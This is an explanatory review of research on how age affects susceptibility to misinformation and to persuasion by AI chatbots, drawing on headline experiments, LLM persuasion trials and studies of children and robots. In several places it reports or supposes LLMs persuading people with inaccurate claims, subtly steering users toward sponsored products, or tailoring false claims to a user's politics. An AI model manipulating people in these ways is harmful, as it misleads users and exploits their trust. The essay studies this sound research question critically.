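*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024), the largest analysis of this kind, pooled 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments. Participants were right 68% of the time. Older people had better discernment and also leaned more towards calling headlines false, so their advantage was greatest on false headlines. If the invented reader Ben is a typical young adult, older adults have some of Ana's judgement and some of Cleo's suspicion. The estimated effect of age on discernment was 0.38, which is fairly large by the standards of this research, compared with 0.42 for the gap between Democrats and Republicans and 0.66 for analytical thinking. Formal education made no clear difference.

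The result is good evidence against the idea that people become gullible in their fifties and sixties, but much weaker evidence about the very old. According to heise online's *Meta-analysis*, the "older adults" were aged 48 to 88. The average participant was 41, with a standard deviation of nearly 16 years. If the ages followed a bell curve, only about 1% of participants, or a little over a hundred people, would have been above 77. The model also estimated one overall trend with age, so discernment could improve until 70 and then fall without the analysis showing it. Sultan and colleagues also point out that older people who take part in online studies are probably more comfortable using the internet than others their age.

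Pehlivanoglu and colleagues compared 243 people aged 61 to 87 with 265 undergraduates. Each participant read six real and six fake news articles in full. The older group correctly identified 85% of the fake articles on everyday subjects and 77% of those about COVID-19. The students identified 83% and 74%, and there was no reliable difference between the groups.

Within the older group, however, some people did worse the older they were. This was true of people who scored poorly on a short reasoning test when they judged the COVID-19 articles, and of people who reported more positive emotions when they judged the everyday articles. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues take this as a sign that vulnerability appears only in very old age. That may be right, but they added the analysis during peer review and the pattern is inconsistent, so it needs further testing.

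Young adults appear to be worse at judging false news. Kyrychenko, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling misinformation susceptibility*, gave a short headline test to 66,242 people in 24 countries. Generation Z, usually defined as people born from about 1997, was more vulnerable than older generations. ScienceAlert notes that the differences between groups were not huge. The test was available only in English, and Ernst (2025), in *Profiling the susceptibility to misinformation*, relays the team's warning that the results may not hold for people with a different first language. The oldest members of Generation Z were about 28 in 2025, so this could be an age effect or a cohort effect.

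Judgement doesn't improve with age in every country, either. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* (2020) reported surveys in which susceptibility to false claims about the pandemic fell with age in Ireland, Spain, Britain and the United States but rose with age in Mexico. The comparison adjusted for education, so differences in schooling between generations don't readily explain the reversal. This suggests that age itself doesn't make people better judges.

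### Why better judges may share more

*Partisanship and older Americans' engagement with dubious political news* (Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler, 2024) combined three representative American surveys (9,944 respondents in all) with records of the respondents' online behaviour. Older people engaged more with dubious news sites than younger people did. Yet they were about as good at telling true headlines from false ones, and they rated the false ones as less accurate than younger people did. The study measured both judgement and engagement in the same samples, so the gap between judging and sharing is real, rather than a result of headline tests missing the people who spread false news, and it needs an explanation.

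Exposure must explain part of the gap in sharing. Suppose a 25-year-old comes across 10 false stories a month and believes 40% of them, like Ben, while a 70-year-old comes across 20 and believes 25%, like Ana. The younger person believes four and the older person five. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults* (2022) gives roughly this doubled exposure for people over 65 on Twitter in 2016. Twice the exposure would be enough to cancel out older people's better judgement, but not to produce a threefold gap in sharing. On Facebook, at least, older people either came across far more false stories than this or were more willing to share them.

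People often share stories for reasons other than accuracy, and the evidence is strongest for politics. Lyons and colleagues found that older Americans were more attached to their party than younger ones, felt colder towards the other party and more strongly favoured headlines that suited their side. They also rated hyperpartisan news, which is technically factual but heavily slanted, as more accurate than younger people did. Many websites on fake-news lists publish such stories alongside invented ones, so some of the "fake news" that older people shared in 2016 may have been slanted rather than false.

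Guilherme Ramos and Leaf Van Boven found much the same in Brazil and the United States in 2022, as CU Boulder's *Older adults share more political misinformation. Here's why* (2025) reports. They showed political headlines to about 700 Brazilians and 1,700 Americans aged 18 to 80 and asked how likely they would be to share each one. In a follow-up, they also asked whether each headline was true. They found no evidence that older people were worse at telling true from false, but older people held news that flattered the other side to a higher standard than news that flattered their own. The pattern held for supporters of different parties in both countries, so it doesn't depend on a two-party system. The study measured what people said they would share, which may differ from what they post.

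Sultan and colleagues found that people of either party were more likely to call a headline true when it suited their politics, which is a change in response bias in signal-detection terms. They found no clear effect on discernment, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. A person can therefore judge headlines well on average and still believe a false story about a politician they detest.

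Repetition also makes false headlines more believable, especially to older people, but it matters less than whether a headline fits their politics. In *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation*, Lyons (2023) surveyed 8,730 Americans, who rated some headlines and then saw them again among new ones, usually a week or more later. On a scale from 1 to 4, one earlier viewing raised the perceived accuracy of false headlines from 2.04 to 2.09 among people aged 18 to 29, and from 1.83 to 1.98 among those aged 60 and over. The effect was three times as large in the older group, but older people still found repeated false headlines less believable than young people found new ones. Lyons tested only one repetition, and seeing a story many times could have a larger effect. Even among people aged 60 and over, a headline's fit with their politics mattered about three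 times as much as repetition.

The psychologists Nadia Brashier and Daniel Schacter argued in 2020 that repetition misleads young and old about equally, but that knowledge can protect older people. For example, they wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that year, repeating the false claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal is likely to fool young adults but not older ones. These positions are compatible if repetition works best on claims that people can't check against what they know, such as a new rumour about a candidate.

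Brashier and Schacter's own explanation for the gap gives more weight to social life. In *Aging in an Era of Fake News* (2020), they pointed to older adults' greater trust, greater difficulty detecting lies and lower concern for accuracy when talking to others. As people age, they lose acquaintances but keep close friends and family, and may assume that those friends wouldn't pass on anything false. They may also share a story to amuse someone or make a moral point. This would explain why older adults report less willingness to share fake news than younger adults do, a finding Royer (2020) notes in a summary of the review. This account is plausible, but researchers can't check it with a headline test given to people one at a time.

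Lack of digital skill is the most popular explanation for why older people share false news, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Many older people came to social media late and have trouble telling advertisements from news. If that lack of skill were the cause, teaching the skills should help older people more than younger people. Lyons and colleagues tested this with ten tips for spotting false news, which improved discernment overall but worked no better for older people. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults*, however, found that a course made older people better at sorting true news from false. This doesn't show that they lacked skills to begin with, because people who were never behind can also improve.

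In a more recent review, *Misinformation and the Aging American*, Lyons (2026) similarly concludes that motives and circumstances explain the gap in both health and politics better than mental decline does. Records of sharing are therefore a poor guide to who is easily misled, because they reflect what people see and what they want their friends to see, as well as what they believe.

### Text, images and voices made by AI

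GPT-2, an early forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, generated the false headlines in the test Kyrychenko and colleagues used. Younger people were worse at rejecting these AI-written claims, despite having grown up with computers. However, the test measured whether people could recognise a false claim, not whether they could recognise AI writing. GPT-2's writing was also weak by today's standards, and a headline is too short to develop much of an argument.

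Recognising that a machine made something is a separate skill, and it is becoming less useful at any age. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice for the original speaker's about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If people do only slightly better than guessing, no large age group can do much better than the rest.

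Brashier and Schacter warned in 2020 that older adults often fail to spot manipulated images. That was a reasonable worry when doctored photographs tended to have flaws such as crooked shadows or smudged edges. As those flaws disappear, younger people should benefit less from their practice at finding them. Frequent use of AI doesn't seem to help either, judging by the research that Bengio and colleagues cite.

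Recognising AI would also be of limited help. People who open a chatbot already know that they are talking to a machine, but they still need to know whether its claims are true. Someone who learned to reject everything written by AI would, like Cleo, discard good information along with bad.

### When the source argues back

In the headline experiments, participants read a claim and decide whether it is true, without any conversation. A chatbot can ask why someone doubts a claim and tailor its argument to that doubt. *Persuasion at Play*, by Angana Borah and colleagues (2025), comes closer to this situation. The researchers had LLMs write persuasive arguments about misinformation, and also ran simulations in which LLM agents with assigned demographic profiles tried to persuade one another. The agents' susceptibility varied with their profiles in ways that resembled differences between groups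 of people. These results may help researchers decide what to test, but they can't establish how real people would respond, because an LLM playing a 75-year-old reproduces what its training text contains about 75-year-olds.

Some of what protects older people from false headlines should also protect them in conversation. Someone who has known for fifty years how a pension or a parliament works can correct a chatbot that gets it wrong. Older people's weakness for claims that favor their political side probably carries over too. A chatbot that learns which party a user supports could present a false claim as good news for that party, and the evidence from Brazil and the United States suggests that older users would examine it less closely.

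Corrections may also wear off sooner for older people. In *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* (2024), younger and older adults read false headlines once or three times and later saw them corrected. Both groups noticed the corrections equally well, but the younger adults remembered them better one to three days later. When people had noticed a correction but then forgotten it, they made more memory errors if the false headline had been repeated. So an older user might accept a chatbot's correction but remember only the falsehood a few days later, although the experiments used headlines and a chatbot's longer explanation may be easier to remember.

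Other advantages are less likely to carry over to chatbots. Sultan and colleagues found that people judged headlines more accurately when the source was visible. A chatbot's answer can blend good and bad sources into one confidently worded paragraph, which hides that clue from readers of all ages. Older adults would lose the most if their better discernment comes from decades of learning which newspapers to trust, but nobody knows how much of it does. Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that people respond to what look like facts, and an LLM can keep supplying them.

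Older people's suspicion of headlines might not extend to chatbots. Brashier and Schacter report that general trust rises with age, and a patient, courteous conversation may feel more like talking to an acquaintance than reading an anonymous post. If the suspicion does extend to chatbots, older people would be harder to mislead but also harder to correct.

Researchers could use signal detection to test whether a chatbot makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or only more willing to call claims true. They could have the chatbot argue for both true and false claims, and ask people of every age to judge the claims before and after the conversation. Suppose Ana, who began by accepting 80% of true claims and 25% of false ones, now accepts 90% of the true ones. If the chatbot only made her more willing to say "true", she should now accept about 41% of the false ones, and her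 discernment would still be 1.52. If she accepts 60% of them, her discernment has dropped to 1.03, so the chatbot has also made her worse at telling true claims from false ones. A trial that used only false claims would record a large shift in both cases, so researchers couldn't distinguish them.

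## Age in randomised trials of AI persuasion on adults

Randomised trials can have adults of different ages hold the same kind of conversation with a chatbot and measure how much it persuades each group. In an influential early example, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot argue people out of conspiracy theories and checked their beliefs again two months later. Later trials leave little doubt that chatbots change adults' minds about politics and influence what they buy.

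The trials provide much less evidence about age. Older voters changed their views less than younger ones in a large Polish trial, while older adults changed theirs somewhat more in a small Japanese experiment. Most other researchers were comparing chatbots with one another or with human persuaders, so they had little reason to design their trials around age.

### How a trial measures persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials. British adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with an LLM instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

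Adjusting for the first rating makes the estimate more precise, but the rating isn't strictly necessary because random assignment already makes the groups comparable. The control group matters more, because erratic answers occur in both groups and tend to cancel out in the comparison. Eaton and colleagues' death-penalty survey had no control group.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. Conversations shifted opinion by 9.4 points on average. Talking to GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for reading a 200-word text it wrote. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

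*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders. Its 6,923 participants chatted by text without being told whether their partner was a person. AI shifted opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public, 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 more than professional canvassers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

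In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations about politics. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. If persuasion fades by the same proportion at every age, a 5-point gap between two age groups would shrink to less than 1 point over that time. But the rate may differ by age, since older adults forgot corrections to false headlines sooner than younger adults did. People who forget an argument sooner may also return to their old opinion sooner, or they may keep the new opinion and forget where it came from.

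### Adjusting for age is not testing for it

Researchers can record everyone's age, and even include it in the analysis, without testing whether it affects persuasion. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and canvassers raised it by about 7. The analysis adjusted for age and several other traits. Reduced to the parts that matter here, it looked like this:

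donation = a + b × AI + c × age

The term c allows older people to be more or less generous in general. But b, the effect of talking to the AI, is the same at every age by assumption. Testing whether age is a moderator takes one more term:

donation = a + b × AI + c × age + d × (AI × age)

If d were −0.1, the AI's effect would shrink by 0.1 points with each year of age, so it would be 5 points smaller at 75 than at 25.

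Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether each of 14 traits changed AI's lead over human persuaders in shifting political opinions. The lead was larger among people who initially agreed less with the persuader's position (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, against 3.7 at the 75th) and among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). None of the other demographic, political and psychological traits reliably changed it.

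Even if age was one of those other traits, AI's lead over human persuaders could be the same at every age while susceptibility to AI varied widely with age. Suppose AI moved 25-year-olds by 17 points and 75-year-olds by 11, while human persuaders moved them by 11 and 5. AI would lead by 6 points at both ages, so the test would find no age difference in that lead, even though both AI and humans persuaded the younger group more.

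### Older voters in Poland

The best evidence that older adults are harder for a chatbot to persuade comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). In experiments on national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, participants talked to an LLM that argued for one of two leading candidates, then rated which candidate they preferred on a 100-point scale. The ratings of people who had talked to opposing chatbots differed by 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each shifted ratings by about half that difference.

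Lin and colleagues looked for the voters who moved most in Canada and Poland using causal forests, a machine-learning method that searches for groups in which a treatment effect differs. A forest consists of many decision trees, each of which splits the sample by the trait and cut-off that best separate people with a large effect from people with a small one. Suppose voters under 50 who talk to opposing chatbots end up 14 points apart and voters over 50 end up 6 points apart, while the gaps for men and women are 10 and 9 points. The tree will split the sample by age, then search for a further split within each age group. A single tree can easily reflect chance differences, so the forest averages the results of all its trees, each built from a different random part of the data.

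The researchers then ranked the traits by how often the trees had split on them, weighting splits by their depth. In Canada, trust in AI ranked first of 19 traits, and people who trusted AI more were persuaded more. In Poland, age ranked first of 18, and older people were persuaded less. The researchers estimated these effects in participants whose data had not been used to train the forest, which guards against chance patterns in the training data.

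The Polish result fits the idea that age protects people most where they already have a view. A 70-year-old has had about 50 years to settle on a party, and a chatbot has only a few minutes to overcome that history. But Lin and colleagues did this analysis after the fact and describe it as exploratory. Counting splits also favours traits like age, which a tree can split at dozens of points, over two-category traits, which it can split at only one. And the ranking measures how useful each trait was for sorting people, not how large the age gap was.

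It's also unclear why age ranks first in Poland and trust in AI ranks first in Canada. Party loyalties may differ more between generations in Poland than in Canada, or the ranking may be partly due to chance. The obvious way to find out is to repeat the Polish experiment with age as the main question.

### Older adults and the trolley problem

The main evidence in the other direction comes from a Japanese study, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026). It compared 56 students aged 19 to 28 with 74 people aged 65 to 83. Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, pulling a lever diverts it so that it kills one person instead. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path.

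Participants rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice the one person, from 1 to 6. An experimenter reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing a case against it. They read the case aloud and answered again. In the switch version, 39% of the older adults and 23% of the students reversed their judgement. In the footbridge version, 41% of the older adults and 32% of the students did.

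The age difference in reversals across both versions was not statistically significant (p = .08). Tamura and colleagues also measured how far people moved along the scale. Older adults moved further overall (p = .03), but only the switch version showed a clear gap. A difference of about 12 percentage points in the share of people who reverse could be important, but detecting it reliably from a single judgement would take about 240 people in each group.

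No participants judged the dilemmas a second time without seeing a counterargument. On the six-point scale, moving from 3 to 4 counts as a reversal. Because the counterargument always opposed the first answer, any random change across the midpoint looks like persuasion. If older people's answers vary more at random, as Krosnick and Alwin found in election surveys, this could account for some of the age gap.

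Tamura and colleagues suggest that older adults may rely on the AI's argument to save mental effort. They gave everyone a full intelligence test, and in the footbridge version, the older adults who reversed scored lower on nine of its ten parts than those who didn't. An extra 15 IQ points was associated with roughly 60% lower odds of reversing. But age predicted reversal only in the switch version, and intelligence only in the footbridge version, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

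The IQ score also compares people with others of their own age. A 75-year-old with a low score may have scored low at 25 too, so the result doesn't show that cognitive decline made anyone easier to persuade. Among the students, test scores made no detectable difference, but their scores varied little, which would make a link hard to detect.

The content of the arguments may also have mattered. Most participants had said they would pull the switch, so most read an argument for the moral rule against sacrificing someone. Earlier research found that older adults give such rules more weight, so the older participants may have found this argument stronger than the students did. If so, a different argument could have moved the students more.

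The two groups also differed in their experience with LLMs, which 84% of the students had used before, compared with 12% of the older adults. Previous use didn't predict reversal once the analysis accounted for age and other traits, which is slight evidence against the idea that the older adults were just impressed by the novelty. But only nine students had never used an LLM and only nine older adults had, so separating age from experience depends heavily on these 18 people. Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate the two.

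### Trusting an AI that is wrong

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) measured whether people keep trusting an AI when it argues persuasively for something false. The 205 American university and online participants each saw 40 test questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong.

People aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers 0.14 points less than right ones. The gap was 0.48 to 0.60 points in the groups between 25 and 64, and 1.07 points in the small group aged 65 and over. Fan and colleagues conclude that susceptibility falls with age. This agrees with the headline tests, in which older adults had better discernment.

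The step from the youngest group to the next looks different when one compares the ratings themselves.

| Age group | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 4.63 | 4.49 | 0.14 |
| 25–34 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 0.51 |

People aged 18 to 24 were worse than people ten years older at telling right answers from wrong ones, mostly because they trusted right answers less. They were hardly more willing to trust wrong answers.

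The same ambiguity affects Fan and colleagues' conclusion about trust in AI. People who strongly trusted AI at the outset showed the largest drop, 1.17 points, which would make them the most discerning group by the measure used for age. Fan and colleagues instead call them especially vulnerable because they still rated wrong answers at 4.61. Either measure is defensible, but age and trust should be judged by the same one. The oldest participants do well by both measures, with a large drop and low trust in wrong answers.

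About 80 of the 205 participants were aged 18 to 24. Many of them probably came from the university, while most older participants probably came from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk workers had each completed at least 500 tasks before the study, so they may have been more practised at spotting errors in a questionnaire. The age comparison also treated each person's 40 answers as if they came from separate people, which can make differences look more certain than they are.

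Older participants more often said that they had relied on what they already knew, which seems to protect people from trusting wrong answers. Among all answers that participants based on their own knowledge, average trust was 5.76 when the AI was right and 4.47 when it was wrong. When they relied on the explanation, the averages were 4.59 and 4.53. On the hardest questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. Older people may therefore lose their advantage on subjects that are new to them.

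### The case for no difference

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues from many survey experiments that a persuasive message moves most groups in the same direction and by similar amounts, however far apart they start. For example, if 25-year-olds rate a policy at 60 and 75-year-olds rate it at 35, a good argument might raise both ratings by nine points. If he is right, age would matter less to who is persuaded. Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported in 2020, from 59 experiments, that political advertisements had small effects regardless of who saw them.

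This view deserves to be taken seriously, partly because researchers are strongly tempted to report differences between groups. If they divide participants into enough groups, one will seem unusually gullible by chance, and a finding that pensioners or teenagers are gullible is easier to publicise than a finding that age makes no difference.

In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the person they were talking to, which in some versions included age, education and political views. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point. If people of different ages needed very different arguments, knowing someone's age should have helped more. The small benefit is some indirect evidence that they don't, but it is very little evidence on whether some ages are more easily persuaded, because the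 same argument could be the best one for both a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old and still move one of them twice as far.

Coppock's evidence also comes largely from short messages that nearly everyone can follow. Chatbot messages of nearly 300 words demand more of a reader, so on McGuire's account age could affect how much people take in as well as how readily they yield. The parallel pattern might not hold for long, dense conversations even if it holds for advertisements.

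I would still expect differences between broad groups of healthy adults to be modest, and certainly smaller than the differences within each group.

 

### How many people it takes

Small differences are also the hardest to find, and the reason is arithmetic. Let σ be how widely people's final ratings vary once the analysis has adjusted for their first ratings. If N people are split evenly between conversation and control, the standard error of the treatment effect, its typical error due to chance, is:

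SE(effect) = 2σ / √N

To compare two equally large age groups, a researcher estimates the effect separately in each, from N/2 people, and subtracts one from the other. Each estimate is less precise because it uses half the people, and the difference inherits the errors of both:

SE(age gap) = √2 × 2σ / √(N/2) = 4σ / √N

The error in the estimated age gap is twice the error in the average effect. Error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. Detecting an age gap as large as the average effect therefore takes four times the sample needed to detect the average effect, and detecting a gap half as large takes sixteen times.

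The margin of error in Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment implies a σ of about 18 points. With that figure, a trial would need roughly these numbers to have an 80% chance of success:

| What the trial should detect | Example | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of 10 points | Everyone moves by 10 | 100 |
| Age gap of 10 points | Younger half 15, older half 5 | 400 |
| Age gap of 5 points | Younger half 12.5, older half 7.5 | 1,600 |
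| Age gap of 2 points | Younger half 11, older half 9 | 10,000 |

These figures are optimistic because they are based on samples in which half of the participants are old. If only one in ten is over 65, detecting a 5-point gap between them and everyone else requires about 4,500 participants. A U-shaped relationship with age is even harder to detect, because it means establishing two slopes.

The Canadian forest analysis used data from 766 people. Even a simple comparison of the younger and older halves of that sample could reliably detect only a gap of about 7 points or more, and the average effect was 10 points. Age could therefore matter a good deal in Canada without ranking first in the analysis. Google DeepMind's nine manipulation experiments averaged about 1,100 participants each. If answers varied as much as in Canada, each experiment could reliably detect an age gap of about 6 points,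 and all nine combined could detect a gap of about 2 points.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a product after talking to one of five LLMs. By chance alone, 20% would have picked a sponsored product. When the models were instructed to persuade subtly, the share ranged from 28.7% with one model to 50.6% with another, yet no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. A comparison of five age groups of the same size would have had the same difficulty detecting a difference this large.

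Combining published trials is of limited help in determining whether age affects susceptibility. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans. Its results on individual factors, such as the model or the topic, were inconclusive, which it attributed to the small number of studies. Comparing average ages across studies would help even less, because most online samples have similar average ages. Analysts would need each participant's age and ratings.

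The 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues are the most promising source of evidence on whether persuasion varies with age. The researchers recorded age along with political knowledge, trust in AI and confidence, and the sample is large enough to detect a gap of a point or two between younger and older adults.

### Traits that may matter more than age

How far people move clearly depends on where they start. In the 2025 trials, those who initially disagreed moved by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants, partly because they had more room to move. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in Americans' likelihood of voting. Among Harris supporters who weren't already certain to vote, those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot ended up 5.2 points more likely to vote than those who talked to the pro-Trump one. The difference was 0.5 points among those who had already rated their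 likelihood at 100%. Older people vote more regularly in most democracies, so a trial of turnout could make them look resistant to persuasion when they were already at the top of the scale.

AI's lead over human persuaders differed by only 1.6 points between people who knew less about the issue and people who knew more. Older adults may know more about politics on average, but the age groups overlap so much in knowledge that the difference could probably explain only a small age gap.

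The evidence on trust in AI is stronger but not entirely consistent. Besides the Canadian result, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) found that people who trusted LLMs more reported larger changes of opinion. Its 770 participants each had four conversations, on topics such as climate change and misinformation. Agreeable and extraverted people also reported more change, as did people who enjoy thinking hard, which suggests that people who are easy to persuade aren't always mentally lazy. These are all psychological traits, so the findings don't rule out a role for age. The study also measured how much people thought their opinions had changed, which can differ from how much they did change.

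Tamura and colleagues found no link between general trust in AI and reversing a moral judgement, but with 130 participants, their margin of error was too wide to rule out a substantial one. In the switch version, the odds of reversing could have been up to twice as high for someone with fairly high trust as for someone with average trust.

People's confidence in their judgement was a better predictor. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale was associated with 43% lower odds of reversing in the switch version, and people who found either dilemma harder were more likely to reverse. The older adults were more confident than the students but still reversed more often. Their odds of reversing in the switch version were about twice the students' before adjustment, and 4.6 times as high after adjustment for confidence and the other traits, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 15. Differences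 in confidence may therefore have hidden part of an age difference, although the sample is too small to show how much.

Whether to adjust for such traits depends on the purpose. If older people were harder to persuade only because they trust AI less, adjusting for trust would make the age gap disappear, even though a typical 70-year-old would still be persuaded less than a typical 30-year-old. A regulator choosing an age limit today needs the unadjusted gap. Predicting how today's 30-year-olds will respond at 70 requires knowing what causes the gap, because they may keep their trust in AI as they age. The Polish forest holds other traits at typical values, so it comes closer to answering the second question.

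### Who is missing from the samples

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited adults who were fluent in English and had signed up to answer surveys online. Tamura and colleagues did more than most to reach older people by drawing their original pool at random from a residents' register. Even so, the older adults who came to the laboratory on two days had an average IQ of 116 for their age, and none reported a history of dementia.

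Online trials could completely miss a rise in susceptibility late in life if people with failing memories don't join the panels. For example, if four in five people over 75 moved by 9 points, like younger adults, and the remaining fifth had failing memories and moved by 20, the average for the age group would be 11.2 points. A trial that included nobody from that fifth would measure 9 points, and susceptibility would appear not to change with age.

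The samples also exclude minors, because online panels of this kind admit only people aged 18 and over. Their data therefore can't be used to compare 16-year-olds with 19-year-olds, which is the comparison that a cutoff at 18 depends on.

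## Children and teenagers

As of December 2026, no completed randomised trial seems to have measured how far an LLM can change the attitudes or behaviour of people under 18, though a small or recent one may have gone unnoticed. So nobody appears to have compared people just under 18 with people just over it. Researchers have instead watched children play games with robots, shown teenagers sample chatbot conversations and surveyed them about what chatbots have told them. Psychologists have also studied for decades how young people respond to their friends. Minors seem easier to influence than adults in some of these studies and harder in others.

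### Why the trials are missing

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* describes a trial with 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15 in 180 Chinese school classes. Parents in half the classes talked to an LLM chatbot about the vaccine over two weeks, and the rest received the usual information. By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. The chatbot affected minors by persuading their parents, whom an age limit on users would not cover.

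In *Effects of low-intensity secondary theory-based Chatbot intervention for adolescents with digital addictions*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe their plan for the other trial, which will test a chatbot on adolescents who have trouble controlling their gaming or social media use.

Both chatbots promote something most parents would welcome, probably because riskier trials on minors are harder to get approved. American rules for federally funded research generally require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, and they allow little risk unless the child stands to benefit. A researcher can ask an adult to spend ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for a conspiracy theory, but an ethics board would be much slower to approve that for a 14-year-old. The trials most likely to go ahead therefore reveal the least about harmful persuasion.

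Sample size is another obstacle. If minors' ratings vary as much as adults' do, a study would need about 800 minors with consenting parents, and an equal number of adults, to detect a 5-point gap between the two groups. Detecting a 2-point gap, which might be realistic between 17- and 19-year-olds, would take 5,000 minors.

### Giving in to robots

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) reports the clearest experiment in which children yielded to machines and adults did not, though it didn't involve a language model. The experiment was based on a test that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. A participant sees a line and says which of three others has the same length. The answer is obvious, but the participant speaks last, after several others who have secretly agreed to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds.

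Sixty adults took the test alone, with three human actors or with three robots about 58 centimetres tall. The human group made adults much less accurate on the 12 rigged rounds, while the robots had no detectable effect. Forty-three children aged 7 to 9 took the test either alone or with the robots, and the robots made them less accurate. The University of Plymouth reported that children scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots, a difference of about one and a half mistakes per child. Of the wrong answers children gave with the robots, 74% matched the robots' answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had chosen at random between the two wrong lines.

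The experiment didn't test the children with a human group, so it can't show whether robots sway them as much as other children would. The children may also have been deferring to the adult in the room, who made eye contact with the robots and called them by name. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that robots will usually have an owner behind them anyway. Their reply is fair and applies equally to a chatbot provided by a school.

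The evidence that children and adults differ is weaker than the title suggests, because only 20 adults sat with the robots and the analysis never compared the two groups directly. The study also had no participants between 9 and 18, so the change could come at any age in that range.

Most importantly, the robots gave no reasons. They pressured people who could see the right answer, and adults resisted. Political arguments from an LLM, however, shift adults' views by about 9 points on average. Adults' resistance to the robots is therefore poor evidence that they will resist a chatbot, and the gap in susceptibility between children and adults could be much smaller when a machine gives arguments.

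### When the machine has been wrong

Children look far less gullible when they can find out whether a machine was right. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults guess the names of unfamiliar objects. In each round, a partner on video, either a robot or a woman, suggested one of three made-up words. The participant chose a word and immediately learned which was right. The partner's first four suggestions were correct and the next four were wrong.

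| Round | Partner's record so far | Children who followed | Adults who followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| 6 | 4 right, 1 wrong | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| 8 | 4 right, 3 wrong | 11–25% | 32–46% |

The ranges cover the different versions of the game. Adults followed the partner more readily from the start and for longer than children did. The drop in trust between the accurate and inaccurate rounds was reliably larger at ages 6 to 7 than among adults. Children aged 4 to 5 were in between and did not differ clearly from either group. Among the children, the older ones trusted the partner less throughout. Flanagan and colleagues describe the result as a U-shape with its lowest point at 6 to 7, though only the side of the U between that age and adulthood is statistically firm.

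The adults' persistence was partly sensible. A blind guess between three words is right a third of the time, and even before the last round the partner had been right in four rounds out of seven, so someone who went by the whole record would have kept following. The children who stopped gave more weight to the latest rounds, which happened to work better in this game.

That defence fails for one version, in which the partner said after each error that it had given the wrong answer on purpose. By round 7, only 7% of children still followed such a human partner, compared with 54% of adults, even though the adults recognised the bad intent. Each of those groups had only 28 people, and the analysis was exploratory. The children also played over a video call with an experimenter who read out every result, while the adults clicked through alone for pay and may not have cared much. Even so, the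 result is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust in machines only falls as people grow up.

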